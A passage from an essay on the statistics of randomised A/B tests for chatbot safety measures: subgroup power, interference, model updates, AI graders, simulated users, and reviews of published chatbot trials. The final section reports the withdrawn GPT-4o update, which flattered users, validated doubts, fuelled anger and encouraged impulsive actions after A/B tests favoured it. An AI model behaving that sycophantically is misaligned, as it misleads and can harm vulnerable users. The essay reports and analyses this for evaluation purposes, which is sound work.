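The argument fails sooner for the groups that matter most to a safety team. At a rate of 0.15%, a billion weekly users include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. A group containing 1% of them, such as newly flagged teenagers who write in one language, has 15,000 members. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% with 80% power takes 21,800 users without a split and 43,500 with one, so the group is too small even if the company enrols all of it. Chen and colleagues describe starting with a small percentage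 of traffic as best practice, because it limits the damage from a bad feature. A trial on 1% of users would include about 150 members of the group.

Heavy users can also be scarce. Fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A trial with a million teenagers would therefore have fewer than 20,000 such users, or fewer than 10,000 in each group after an even split.

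Some outcomes are too rare for even a trial of the entire user base to detect an effect reliably. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If OpenAI had given half of all ChatGPT users a measure that cut referrals by 25%, it would have expected about 75 referrals in that half and 100 in the other. These are the same counts as in the group of 10,000 flagged users, so the trial would have had the same 60% power.

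A company can partly make up for small groups by running the trial longer or testing fewer groups. If it splits the sample, it should split each group separately. Bi and colleagues warn that a random split may leave one part without any users from a rare group.

More users don't help much if the company can't tell who belongs to the group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites research linking suicidal thoughts with the feeling of being a burden to others, and suggests that how people see their relationships may affect their willingness to seek support. A message that tells users to call a friend might harm those who feel like a burden, but the company has no record of who they are. If they made up 5% of newly flagged users and the message affected nobody else, the average effect on newly flagged users would be a twentieth of the effect on this group, and the company would need about 400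 times as many users to detect it as it would if it could test the group alone.

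## Where the assumptions of randomised testing fail for chatbots

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that each user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment, that the safety measure stays the same throughout the trial, and that the company measures outcomes the same way in both arms. A live chatbot can break all of these assumptions. Enrolling more users does not help and can even make matters worse, because a large trial detects small differences that the safety measure did not cause.

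### When one user's assignment affects another

Interference means that one user's outcome depends on other users' assignments. Users may share a household or an account, compete for the same servers, or supply training data for the same model. Each user's potential outcome then depends on the whole list of assignments $z$, and the sharp null becomes

$$Y_i(z) = Y_i(z') \quad \text{for every user } i \text{ and all assignments } z \text{ and } z'.$$

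The ordinary randomization test still works for the hypothesis that no assignment changes anybody's outcome. Under that hypothesis, the analyst can fill in every missing outcome, so the p-value is exact however the users are connected (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015, *Exact P-values for Network Interference*).

Interference, where one user's assignment affects another user, changes what a rejection means. Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, notes that the null hypothesis is that neither a user's own assignment nor other users' assignments affect that user. A rejection shows only that at least one of these two claims is false. The test can also miss interference completely. If a measure slows the chatbot equally for users with and without it, the slowdown creates no difference between the two arms.

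A test of one group can go wrong because of people outside it. Suppose the company assigns the crisis message by household, and some newly flagged users live with previously flagged ones. Newly flagged users ignore the message, but previously flagged users who see it persuade their housemates to call a helpline. If the analyst tests newly flagged users by re-drawing the assignments of whole households, the test will produce too many false positives, because a household's assignment affects these users' outcomes even though their own messages do not.

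The conditional tests described earlier remove this problem by holding outside assignments fixed, but households with a previously flagged member then no longer contribute to the test.

Interference within the group remains, so the test can reject because newly flagged users influence each other, even if nobody responds to their own message. The result also applies only to the assignments that users outside the group received during the trial. If half of previously flagged users had the message then, the test doesn't show what would happen once all of them had it.

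If newly flagged users' messages affect previously flagged users' outcomes, a different draw within the group would have changed an outcome model fitted to everyone. The proof that AdaSplit is valid does not cover this case, because it assumes that a different draw leaves every outcome unchanged. The analyst can avoid the problem by fitting the outcome model to data from before the trial, or only to members of the group.

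### Testing for spillover

A company can test whether users affect each other, which statisticians call spillover. In a method from Athey and colleagues, the company keeps the assignments of a chosen set of focal users fixed and re-draws the assignments of others. Suppose eight users without the measure each have one friend on the chatbot, and the company gave the measure to four of the eight friends. If friends' assignments don't matter, the eight users' outcomes would have been the same whichever four friends the company picked. There are 70 ways to pick four friends from eight, so the calculation is the same as in the earlier example with eight users.

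The choice of focal users affects the power of the test but not its validity. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) suggests choosing one member of each household and notes that the test can detect only the effects that other people's assignments have on the focal users.

Yanagi warns that running this test first, and ignoring interference if the result is not significant, can distort the error rate of the second test, because the trials that reach it are a selected set. The correction is to re-draw only assignments that would have led to the same result in the first test. Yanagi proves that, among trials with that first result, the second test then has the stated error rate at any sample size.

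The correction still depends on the assumption the analyst adopts after the spillover test. If the test detects no spillover, Yanagi's method proceeds as if there were none, even though a test with few users could easily have missed it. If the test detects spillover, the method assumes that a user's outcome depends only on the user's own assignment and on how many people in the same cluster have the measure.

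### Shared training data

Companies use people's behaviour to improve their models, so giving some users a new feature can change what other users see. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed a trial on a recommendation system with millions of users. The trial randomised by country, and users in the treated countries saw newer content. In the control countries whose tastes overlapped most with those of treated countries, users also watched newer content, probably because the system used the same data to make recommendations for both groups. This evidence is a correlation between countries, which Brennan and colleagues say is not fully rigorous.

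If a company tested a less flattering chatbot while training both versions on ratings from all users, the versions could become more alike. The test of no effect on anyone would keep its false positive rate but lose power, and the difference between the arms would no longer show what a full launch would do.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that shared data can even reverse a comparison between algorithms that learn by trial and error. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two helpline messages, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each once and then always uses the one with the better record. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the better message fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The algorithm then never uses the better message again, so its expected losses grow in proportion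 to the number of users. A more careful algorithm keeps trying messages with short records, and its losses grow only logarithmically.

If the two algorithms share data, the careful one's experiments give the greedy one the data it would otherwise lack. The greedy algorithm's expected losses then stay below a fixed limit however long the trial runs, while the careful one still incurs losses from its experiments. So the greedy algorithm looks better in the trial, although it would do much worse alone. If the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, sharing data doesn't change which one looks better.

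Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign for a company expanding a trial. If the average outcome over all users gets worse as the company sends more traffic to the apparently better version, that version may actually be the worse one.

For most safety measures, the simplest fix is to stop updating the chatbot and its classifiers until the trial ends. If that is impractical, the company can train each arm's model only on that arm's data. But models trained on less data usually perform worse, so if one arm has 5% of users and the other 95%, the smaller arm's model will usually lose more performance. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the two arms are equal in size and everyone else gets the ordinary version but is left out of the comparison.

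If each arm uses copies of the same model that learn from different users, the copies will drift apart, so the arms may differ even when the measure does nothing. A randomization test that shuffles individual users doesn't reproduce this drift. The company would need to train several separate copies in each arm, and the test would have to shuffle which copies are labelled as having the measure. With three copies in each arm there are only 20 possible assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

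### Shared computing capacity and staff

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of shared capacity at Netflix. The company wanted to know whether limiting the data rate of its videos would relieve congested internet connections. In an ordinary A/B test, the limit seemed to make things slightly worse.

The researchers then used two similar, regularly congested links to the same internet provider. They limited 95% of video sessions on one link and 5% on the other. The experiment covered about 14 million sessions in five days. The table gives average download speeds, scaled so that unlimited sessions on the mostly unlimited link average 100.

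| Link | Unlimited sessions | Limited sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sessions limited | 100 | about 95 |
| 95% of sessions limited | 116 | 112 |

On each link, limited sessions were about 5% slower than unlimited ones. But limiting nearly everyone raised speeds by 12%, because the link was congested for less of the day. Unlimited sessions gained even more, so the ordinary comparison within each link wrongly suggested that limiting reduced speeds.

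Spang and colleagues express the problem with two quantities. Let $\mu_1(p)$ and $\mu_0(p)$ be the average outcomes of treated and untreated users when a share $p$ of users is treated. An A/B test estimates

$$\mu_1(p) - \mu_0(p),$$

while the effect of launching the feature for everyone is

$$\mu_1(1) - \mu_0(0).$$

The two effects are equal without interference, but here they had opposite signs. A randomization test would have correctly rejected the hypothesis of no effect, but a company that relied on the direction of the result would have abandoned a useful change.

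A chatbot company could face this problem if a measure sends distressed users to a slower model or adds a second model that checks each reply. It could compare separate groups of servers, but with only two groups, one treated and one not, an exact p-value can't fall below one half. Netflix had thousands of links and found only two suitable for the study. A company can also switch the measure on and off for everyone at random times, or watch how untreated users' outcomes change during a gradual rollout. The rollout is easier to arrange, but holidays and other software changes can also affect outcomes while it is under way.

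Human reviewers also have limited capacity. Suppose a measure sends worrying conversations to reviewers who can handle 500 a day. In a trial on half of users, 400 conversations arrive each day and the reviewers read them all. After a full launch, 800 arrive each day and 300 go unread. The benefit measured in the trial was real, but the company can't reproduce it at full scale.

The alerts reviewers have already seen may also change how they treat later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways in which earlier cases could affect the next decision of a judge who receives computer-generated risk scores in some cases: judges may follow the scores more when they see them often, less when too many cases are rated high-risk, and less after seeing the scores make mistakes. Similarly, a reviewer who has read many false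 alarms may take the next alert less seriously. To measure this, a company could randomly give reviewers different shares of alerts and treat the reviewer as the unit of analysis.

### The cost of keeping connected users together

Assigning connected users to the same arm reduces interference, but this is hard when connections extend across the whole network. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe the problem at LinkedIn, where viewers affect the creators whose posts they read. They grouped viewers around 2.2 million creators, but about 30% of the creators' connections, weighted by past activity, were still to viewers in the opposite arm.

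Dropping every creator with more than 20% of such connections removed 85% of the creators but reduced the overall figure only from 30.03% to 28.73%, because the dropped creators' viewers were still connected to the remaining creators. Removing the worst cases a few at a time and reassigning their viewers worked better, bringing the figure below 10%.

Chatbot users who live together or work in one team should usually be easier to separate from others. But any method that drops highly connected users can leave an unrepresentative sample, as Su and Yan found with creators. If a company is looking for harm in a small group, the dropped users might include most of that group.

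### Random replies

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a user's outcome may depend on chance as well as on the measure. This does not invalidate the randomization test. If the measure does not change any user's probability of each outcome, and the random variation is independent between users, then the observed outcomes carry no information about who had the measure, and the analyst can keep them fixed while re-drawing the assignments. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* proves that its test is valid for outcomes with this kind of random noise.

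Random replies make the hypothesis slightly weaker, because the test then concerns each user's chances of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. With a different model, a user might get a different reply and have a different outcome on a particular day, even if the chances are the same. Random replies also reduce power. If they account for a fifth of the variance in outcomes, the trial needs 25% more users than it would if the replies were the same every time.

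Chance events that affect a whole arm are more dangerous. Suppose the company runs the two arms on different servers, and one set is slower during the trial. With 5,000 users in each arm and a standard deviation of 5 messages, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.1. If server problems shift that difference by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result in about 17% of trials of a measure that has no effect. With 20,000 users in each arm, this rises to 38%. Assignment did affect outcomes, but only because it determined which servers people used. The company can avoid this by running both arms on the same servers.

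### Model updates during a trial

An update that reaches both arms at once causes problems when the company also changes the share of users who get the measure, even though users' assignments are still random. Suppose a company gives the measure to 10% of new users, updates the chatbot, and then raises the share to 50%. The update reduces bad outcomes from 3% to 2%, and the measure has no effect.

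| Enrolled | With the measure | Without it | Bad outcomes in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 9,000 | 3% |
| After the update | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2% |

Over the whole trial, 2.2% of users with the measure have a bad outcome, compared with 2.6% of those without it. If the analyst shuffles all 20,000 users together, the two-sided p-value is about 0.048, even though the measure had no effect. The analyst can fix this by re-drawing assignments separately for users enrolled before and after the update, using each period's actual assignment probabilities, and comparing users only with others from the same period.

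If the chatbot's model is updated during a trial, a valid test can give a result that no longer applies. Suppose a measure raises help-seeking by six points with the old model and lowers it by two with the new one. A trial split evenly between the models shows a gain of two points, so the company might launch a measure that does harm with the model it now uses. The company should record the model version behind every conversation and compare the two arms again using only outcomes after the update. This comparison is still randomised, because the company assigned everyone before the outcomes occurred, but it uses less data. If an update reaches only one arm, no analysis of that trial alone can separate the update's effect from the measure's.

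### Memory and carry-over

Many chatbots store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. If a company assigns each user to one arm for the whole trial, any influence the measure has through those notes is part of its effect. The notes become a problem when the company switches the measure on and off for the same person, because notes stored under one condition can affect conversations under the other.

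Suppose a measure prevents two distress messages in the conversation where it is on, and one more in the next conversation because the chatbot remembers what was said. The company flips a coin before each conversation to decide whether the measure is on. Half the conversations in each arm follow one with the measure on, so both arms benefit equally from carry-over. The difference between the arms is therefore two messages per conversation, although keeping the measure on all the time would prevent three.

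The test keeps its error rate under the hypothesis that the measure affects no conversation, now or later, but not under the narrower hypothesis that the measure has no immediate effect, because that hypothesis leaves later outcomes unspecified. Li and colleagues mention a similar difficulty for online shops that alternate between algorithms, where one algorithm may recommend a product that the customer buys after the shop has switched to the other.

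A company can leave a gap between periods or keep the chatbot's memories of conversations with the measure separate from those without it. But users can still remember a helpline number and use it later, so it is safer to assign a crisis message by user.

### Conversations, users and accounts

Randomising conversations but analysing users can make a measure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half of users are occasional users who have one conversation during the trial, half are frequent users who have five, and the company flips a coin for each conversation. The analyst compares users who ever had the measure with those who never did. An occasional user has a 50% chance of getting the measure at least once, and a frequent user has a 97% chance. Frequent users therefore make up 66% of the first group and only 6% of the second. If 4% of frequent users and 1% of occasional users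 have a bad outcome whether or not they get the measure, the rates in the two groups are 3.0% and 1.2%, so the measure appears to more than double the risk.

Shuffling the labels "ever" and "never" among users would give a false alarm. A valid test repeats the coin flip for every conversation and recomputes each user's label. But comparing "ever" users with "never" users still mixes the measure's effect with how often people use the chatbot, so it is better to randomise users instead of conversations.

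The opposite mistake is to assign users but analyse their conversations as if each had its own coin flip. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than this analysis assumes by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of about 31%. The analyst can correct this after the trial by calculating one outcome per user and re-drawing users' assignments. Netflix sessions can share the same congestion, so Spang and colleagues similarly averaged their data by hour before calculating standard errors, which made their confidence intervals much wider.

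A person with a work account and a private one can end up in both arms. If the company flips a coin for each account, the test of no effect on anyone is still valid, even though it counts that person twice. But the measured effect shrinks. Suppose the crisis message works on a person who sees it on either account, and a fifth of all accounts belong to people with two. Among those people's accounts that don't show the message, half have a partner account that does, so the difference between the arms falls by 10%. The company would need about 23% more users to make up for this.

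When payment details or devices reveal that two accounts belong to one person, the company can assign them together and re-draw their assignments together. When several people share an account, the company can still test accounts, but it may put some users in the wrong subgroup. For example, a teenager who uses a parent's account would count as an adult.

### Groups that the measure changes

A company might want to know how a less flattering chatbot affects distressed users. If it defines distressed users as everyone flagged during the trial, the less flattering chatbot can change who is in that group. Suppose each arm has the same number of users, and the less flattering chatbot makes half of the mildly distressed users stop talking about their feelings. Suppose also that it doesn't change anyone's risk of a bad outcome, which is 2% for mildly distressed users and 10% for severely distressed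 ones.

| Flagged during the trial | Ordinary chatbot | Less flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly distressed | 600 users, 12 bad outcomes | 300 users, 6 bad outcomes |
| Severely distressed | 400 users, 40 bad outcomes | 400 users, 40 bad outcomes |
| All flagged users | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The less flattering version looks harmful because its flagged users are more severely distressed on average. A one-sided test for harm at the 5% level would give a false alarm in about 32% of such trials, or about 98% with ten times as many users. Shuffling assignments among flagged users doesn't help, because different people would have been flagged under another assignment.

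The best fix is to define groups using data collected before assignment, as with the newly and previously flagged users. This works for any measure, but it misses people who first become distressed during the trial.

For a measure that acts only after a trigger, the company can include those people by logging the first moment at which the measure would have appeared. With the crisis message, this works as follows:

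1. The same classifier runs on every conversation in both arms, before the feature has any chance to act.
2. When it first flags a user, the company records the time, whether or not the user then sees the message.
3. The analyst includes every user with such a record and counts outcomes from that time onwards.
4. The test re-draws assignments among those users.

Users in both arms have the same experience until their first flag, so the message can't affect who is flagged at least once. But a user who has seen the message may stop mentioning distress, so it isn't safe to compare only users flagged at least three times. The method also fails if people change their behaviour because a friend told them about the message. It doesn't work for testing a less flattering model either, because the model may affect users from its first reply.

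A simple check is to count the users in each arm. With equal arms, about 850 of the 1,700 flagged users in the example should have the less flattering version. Only 700 do, which is more than seven standard deviations too low. Equal numbers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a measure can add some people to a group and remove as many others.

### Users who leave

A safety measure can also change which users remain in the data. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users, of whom 100 would have a bad outcome whatever the chatbot did. Everyone in the untreated arm stays. In the other arm, a break reminder drives away 100 users, including 40 of those with bad outcomes. Among the 900 who remain, 60 have a bad outcome, so the rate appears to fall from 10% to 6.7%. The one-sided p-value for a benefit is below 0.01, although the reminder prevented no bad outcomes.

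The company can restore validity by allowing for every possible outcome among the missing users. If none of them had a bad outcome, the treated rate would be 6%, and if all did, it would be 16%. The true effect therefore lies between a fall of four percentage points and a rise of six. To test for a benefit, the analyst fills in the missing outcomes to give the largest possible p-value. Here that means assuming everyone who left had a bad outcome, which removes the apparent benefit.

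This method is very cautious when many outcomes are missing. In the Koko trial, most flagged users never answered the follow-up, so the worst case would allow for almost any result. A company can learn more by contacting a random sample of the people who left, or by choosing an outcome that it can observe for everyone, such as "left the chatbot or had a bad outcome". In the example, that outcome rises from 10% to 16%, and the randomization test for it is exact. But leaving isn't always harmful, since some people may have found help elsewhere.

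### AI graders

Reading every conversation by hand is too slow for a large trial, so a company may use a language model to grade them. The grader's error rates can differ between the two arms. Suppose 2% of conversations in each arm contain a real crisis, and the grader finds 90% of these in both arms. It wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations in the untreated arm and 2% in the treated arm, where the helpline text causes more errors. It therefore reports crises in 2.8% of untreated conversations and 3.8% of treated ones. With 5,000 conversations in each arm, one per user, a one-sided test for harm would raise a false alarm in about 87% of trials.

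The test is still valid for the hypothesis that the measure doesn't change the grades, but it is a mistake to treat the grades as the outcome itself. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about experiments on how to train AI models. An experiment can remain sound when a substitute replaces the outcome, but it may then measure the wrong effect.

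A company can remove the helpline text before grading, or show the grader only what users wrote. If the measure changes none of the users' messages, their grades would then be the same under any assignment. Both methods work less well when the measure changes how people write, because someone may use milder words after seeing the helpline text and still be in as much danger.

So it is worth having people grade a random sample of conversations from each arm, without telling them which arm each came from. In this example, the company would need about 2,700 human grades per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the grader's bias. It can also use the sample to correct the rate in each arm, but the corrected comparison no longer has an exact p-value.

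### Simulated users

Some companies and researchers replace the human participants with language models. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) compared such simulations with 417 real A/B tests from Upworthy, a website that tried different headlines on its visitors. In each test, one headline was a question and the other was not. The language model GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click each headline, and the researchers averaged ten predictions.

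| Method | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 |
| Language model alone | −0.045 |
| Language model, corrected with a random forest | −0.079 |
| Language model, corrected with boosted trees | −0.072 |

The model got the direction right but recovered only 39% of the effect. The corrections used real clicks to estimate how the model's predictions related to people's behaviour, and they raised the estimates to about two-thirds of the human effect. The remaining gap could be due to chance, and 417 tests were too few to tell whether it was real.

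Persson and colleagues set out two conditions under which a corrected simulation gives the right average effect. First, once the analyst knows a person's characteristics and the model's answer, the treatment must provide no further information about how the person will behave. Second, the relationship between the model's answers and human behaviour must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used for the correction.

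Random variation in the model's answers can break the first condition and pull estimates towards zero. Under a simple linear model, the analyst recovers a fraction

$$R_K = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2/K}$$

of the true effect, where $v$ is the variance of the model's average answer among people with the same characteristics, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of answers averaged. In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, one answer per person gave an estimate of about 0.02, and 200 answers gave 0.28.

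A randomization test on simulated users controls false alarms about those users but gives no guarantee about real people. Simulating more users doesn't help, because if the simulation is biased, a larger sample only produces a smaller p-value for the wrong effect.

Persson and colleagues propose a partial check using earlier trials with people. The analyst fits the correction on one part of the data, then uses another part to test whether its average error is zero in each arm. The test can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't show that the correction will work for a new measure. In one of their simulations, a correction learned from earlier treatments underestimated the effect of a new one by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72. A new crisis message would also be a new treatment, so a company would still need at least a small trial with real users.

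## Randomised trials and company A/B tests of chatbots

Researchers have run several randomised trials of chatbots with real people. Most varied the chatbot or the amount of conversation, so they show more about the effects of chatbots than about the effects of safety measures. Companies also run A/B tests inside their products. In April 2025, one of these tests favoured a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

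### Assigned conditions and voluntary use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The nine conditions combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three types of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). The assigned conditions had no significant effects, but the people who chose to chat longest tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend more on the chatbot.

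Only the comparison between conditions is randomised. Participants chose how long to chat, and loneliness may lead people to chat more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no control group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that without such a group, changes over the four weeks may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

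In a much larger trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The participants were 12,365 adults in France, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Compared with the control group, the people who had the conversations became lonelier and more depressed, were less satisfied with their lives and ate dinner alone more often.

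This is causal evidence that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier, at least when researchers ask people to have them. It makes a causal explanation of the earlier correlation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because people who choose to chat for hours may differ from people who agree to chat once a day.

The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students texted with a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, texted with an unfamiliar first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Texting with another student reduced loneliness, but texting with the chatbot did not.

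### A randomised safety prompt

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that did randomise a safety measure. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of the nine conditions, the chatbot gave advice on health, careers or relationships. These conditions varied whether the chatbot had a safety-oriented prompt based on methods from psychological therapy, whether its advice was meant to be actionable, and whether it had personal information about the user. In the ninth condition, participants talked about their hobbies.

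Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby condition. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The safety prompt had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice, though it slightly reduced the number of suggestions in conversations of the same length.

The prompt had no clear effect on harmful advice either. A classifier screened every reply, and the system replaced flagged replies before participants saw them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on the safety of the advice.

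Twenty-two people are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose 20 of them were in the advice conditions, half of which had the safety prompt. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level would be significant only if at least 15 of the 20 were in the conditions without the prompt. If the prompt halved the number of people affected, the test would detect this only about 30% of the time. The test would reach 80% power only if the prompt prevented about three-quarters of the cases.

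The trial was also too small to find modest differences between groups of users. Detecting a group difference of about four percentage points, the size of the effect of personal information, with 80% power would take roughly 14,000 people in the advice conditions, and the trial had about 2,000. The researchers found that people with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow advice, and that 62% of those who rated their problem as very serious also followed it. These findings are correlational, because the trial did not randomise how serious people's problems were.

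### Comparing vulnerable users with others

Guingrich and Graziano looked directly at vulnerable users. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day over 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They analysed the 155 who finished and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the 78 people in the chatbot group who had finished the study into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others. It used their answers from the first day about mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. The vulnerable people and the others did not differ significantly in how much they said the chatbot had affected their social lives (p = 0.40).

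This result does not show that the chatbot affected both groups equally. Measuring its effect in each group requires comparing people who had the chatbot with people who didn't, but the analysis compared vulnerable people with the rest among those who all had it. Its rank-sum test in effect shuffles the label "vulnerable", which nobody assigned at random, so the guarantee of a randomization test does not apply. The researchers ran the same comparison among the people who played word games and again found no significant result. A better analysis would sort all 155 people into the two groups together, then compare the chatbot's effect between the groups.

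The outcome measure also didn't distinguish harm from help. Participants rated the chatbot's impact from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the analysis used the distance from the neutral score of 4. If every vulnerable person had answered 2 and everyone else had answered 6, both groups would have had a distance of 2 and the test would have shown no difference between them.

Even with a better analysis, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The table gives the smallest effects, in standard deviations of the outcome, that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power without adjusting for users' characteristics.

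| Comparison | People | Average effect | Difference between two equal groups | Difference if one group is a tenth of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot or word games | 155 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Two ways of chatting with ChatGPT | 654 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Safety prompt or minimal prompt | 2,046 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Daily AI conversations or usual behaviour, as planned | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

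Adjusting for the same outcome measured before the trial would reduce all these figures, by about 29% if the two measurements had a correlation of 0.7.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, call an effect of 0.10 standard deviations a common benchmark in survey experiments. Only the French trial was large enough to detect even an average effect of that size. Its power to detect a 0.10 difference in effect between two equal groups of participants would be about 61% with the planned 8,000 people, or 79% if all 12,365 were in the analysis. The companion trial would have had about a 15% chance of detecting such a difference between its vulnerable participants and the others, even if it were three times as large. Its finding of no effect on loneliness is therefore compatible with the harm the French trial found.

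The French plan also handles groups more carefully. It lists them in advance: people with high or low initial loneliness, remote workers, men and women, five age bands, and people with and without partners. To test whether effects differ between groups, it adds an interaction between the assignment and each characteristic to the regression. The plan specifies a correction for testing several outcomes but not for testing several characteristics, which takes at least eight comparisons per outcome. If those comparisons were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34%.

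Neither the companion trial nor the French trial's plan models individual effects or splits the sample. This is sensible for the French trial, because its groups are fixed in advance and it needs all its users to detect small differences.

### Refusals and the user's motive

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. Each of the 480 participants rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings. Before each request, the participant read a role to play. In one example, the participant asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to use against certain groups of people. Some participants saw the chatbot comply with the benign requests and refuse the malicious ones, and the rest saw the reverse.

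The chatbot refused in four ways. It declined flatly, declined with an explanation, offered related information instead, or gave a vague answer without saying it was holding anything back. The researchers call the last of these partial compliance.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the interaction terms in their regression as showing that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals. A company with a refusal rule needs to know whether the effect of refusing depends on motive in this way. They also report that motive had a negligible effect on people's ratings, which is roughly true of the average rating.

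The regression as a whole supports the opposite conclusion. It also includes a term for "misaligned" replies, meaning refusals of benign requests and compliance with malicious ones. The motive and the reply together determine whether a reply is misaligned, so the interaction terms can't be interpreted on their own. The table adds up all the relevant terms to show how much each kind of refusal lowered satisfaction on a seven-point scale, compared with full compliance for the same motive.

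| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 3.16 | 2.21 |
| Related information instead | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| Partial compliance | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Refusals therefore lowered satisfaction more when the motive was benign. Each row's average matches the paper's simpler regression, which ignores motive. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the one-point gap for flat refusals is more than three standard errors from zero, even after allowing for correlation between each person's ratings. The gap for partial compliance is about one standard error from zero and could easily be due to chance.

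The paper's regressions treat the 3,840 ratings as independent. A randomization test would instead reassign whole participants to conditions, keeping each person's eight ratings together. Motive was randomised because roles were assigned at random, but people pretending to have bad intentions may not react like people who really have them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The Koko and Nextdoor trials described in the first section randomised safety measures in live services, but neither tested a current general-purpose chatbot. Trials in such chatbots can be very large, but their value depends on what the company measures.

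OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested updates to ChatGPT at the time. A new model first went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and safety checks. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. If the model passed, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measured whether people liked it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

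In spring 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees.

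The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH "felt off". It seemed to prolong conversations and praise the user too much. Members of the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. In OpenAI's slightly different account, some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the doubts of a few experts against good evaluations and favourable A/B tests, and released the update.

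OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately about ChatGPT's excessive praise. When jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

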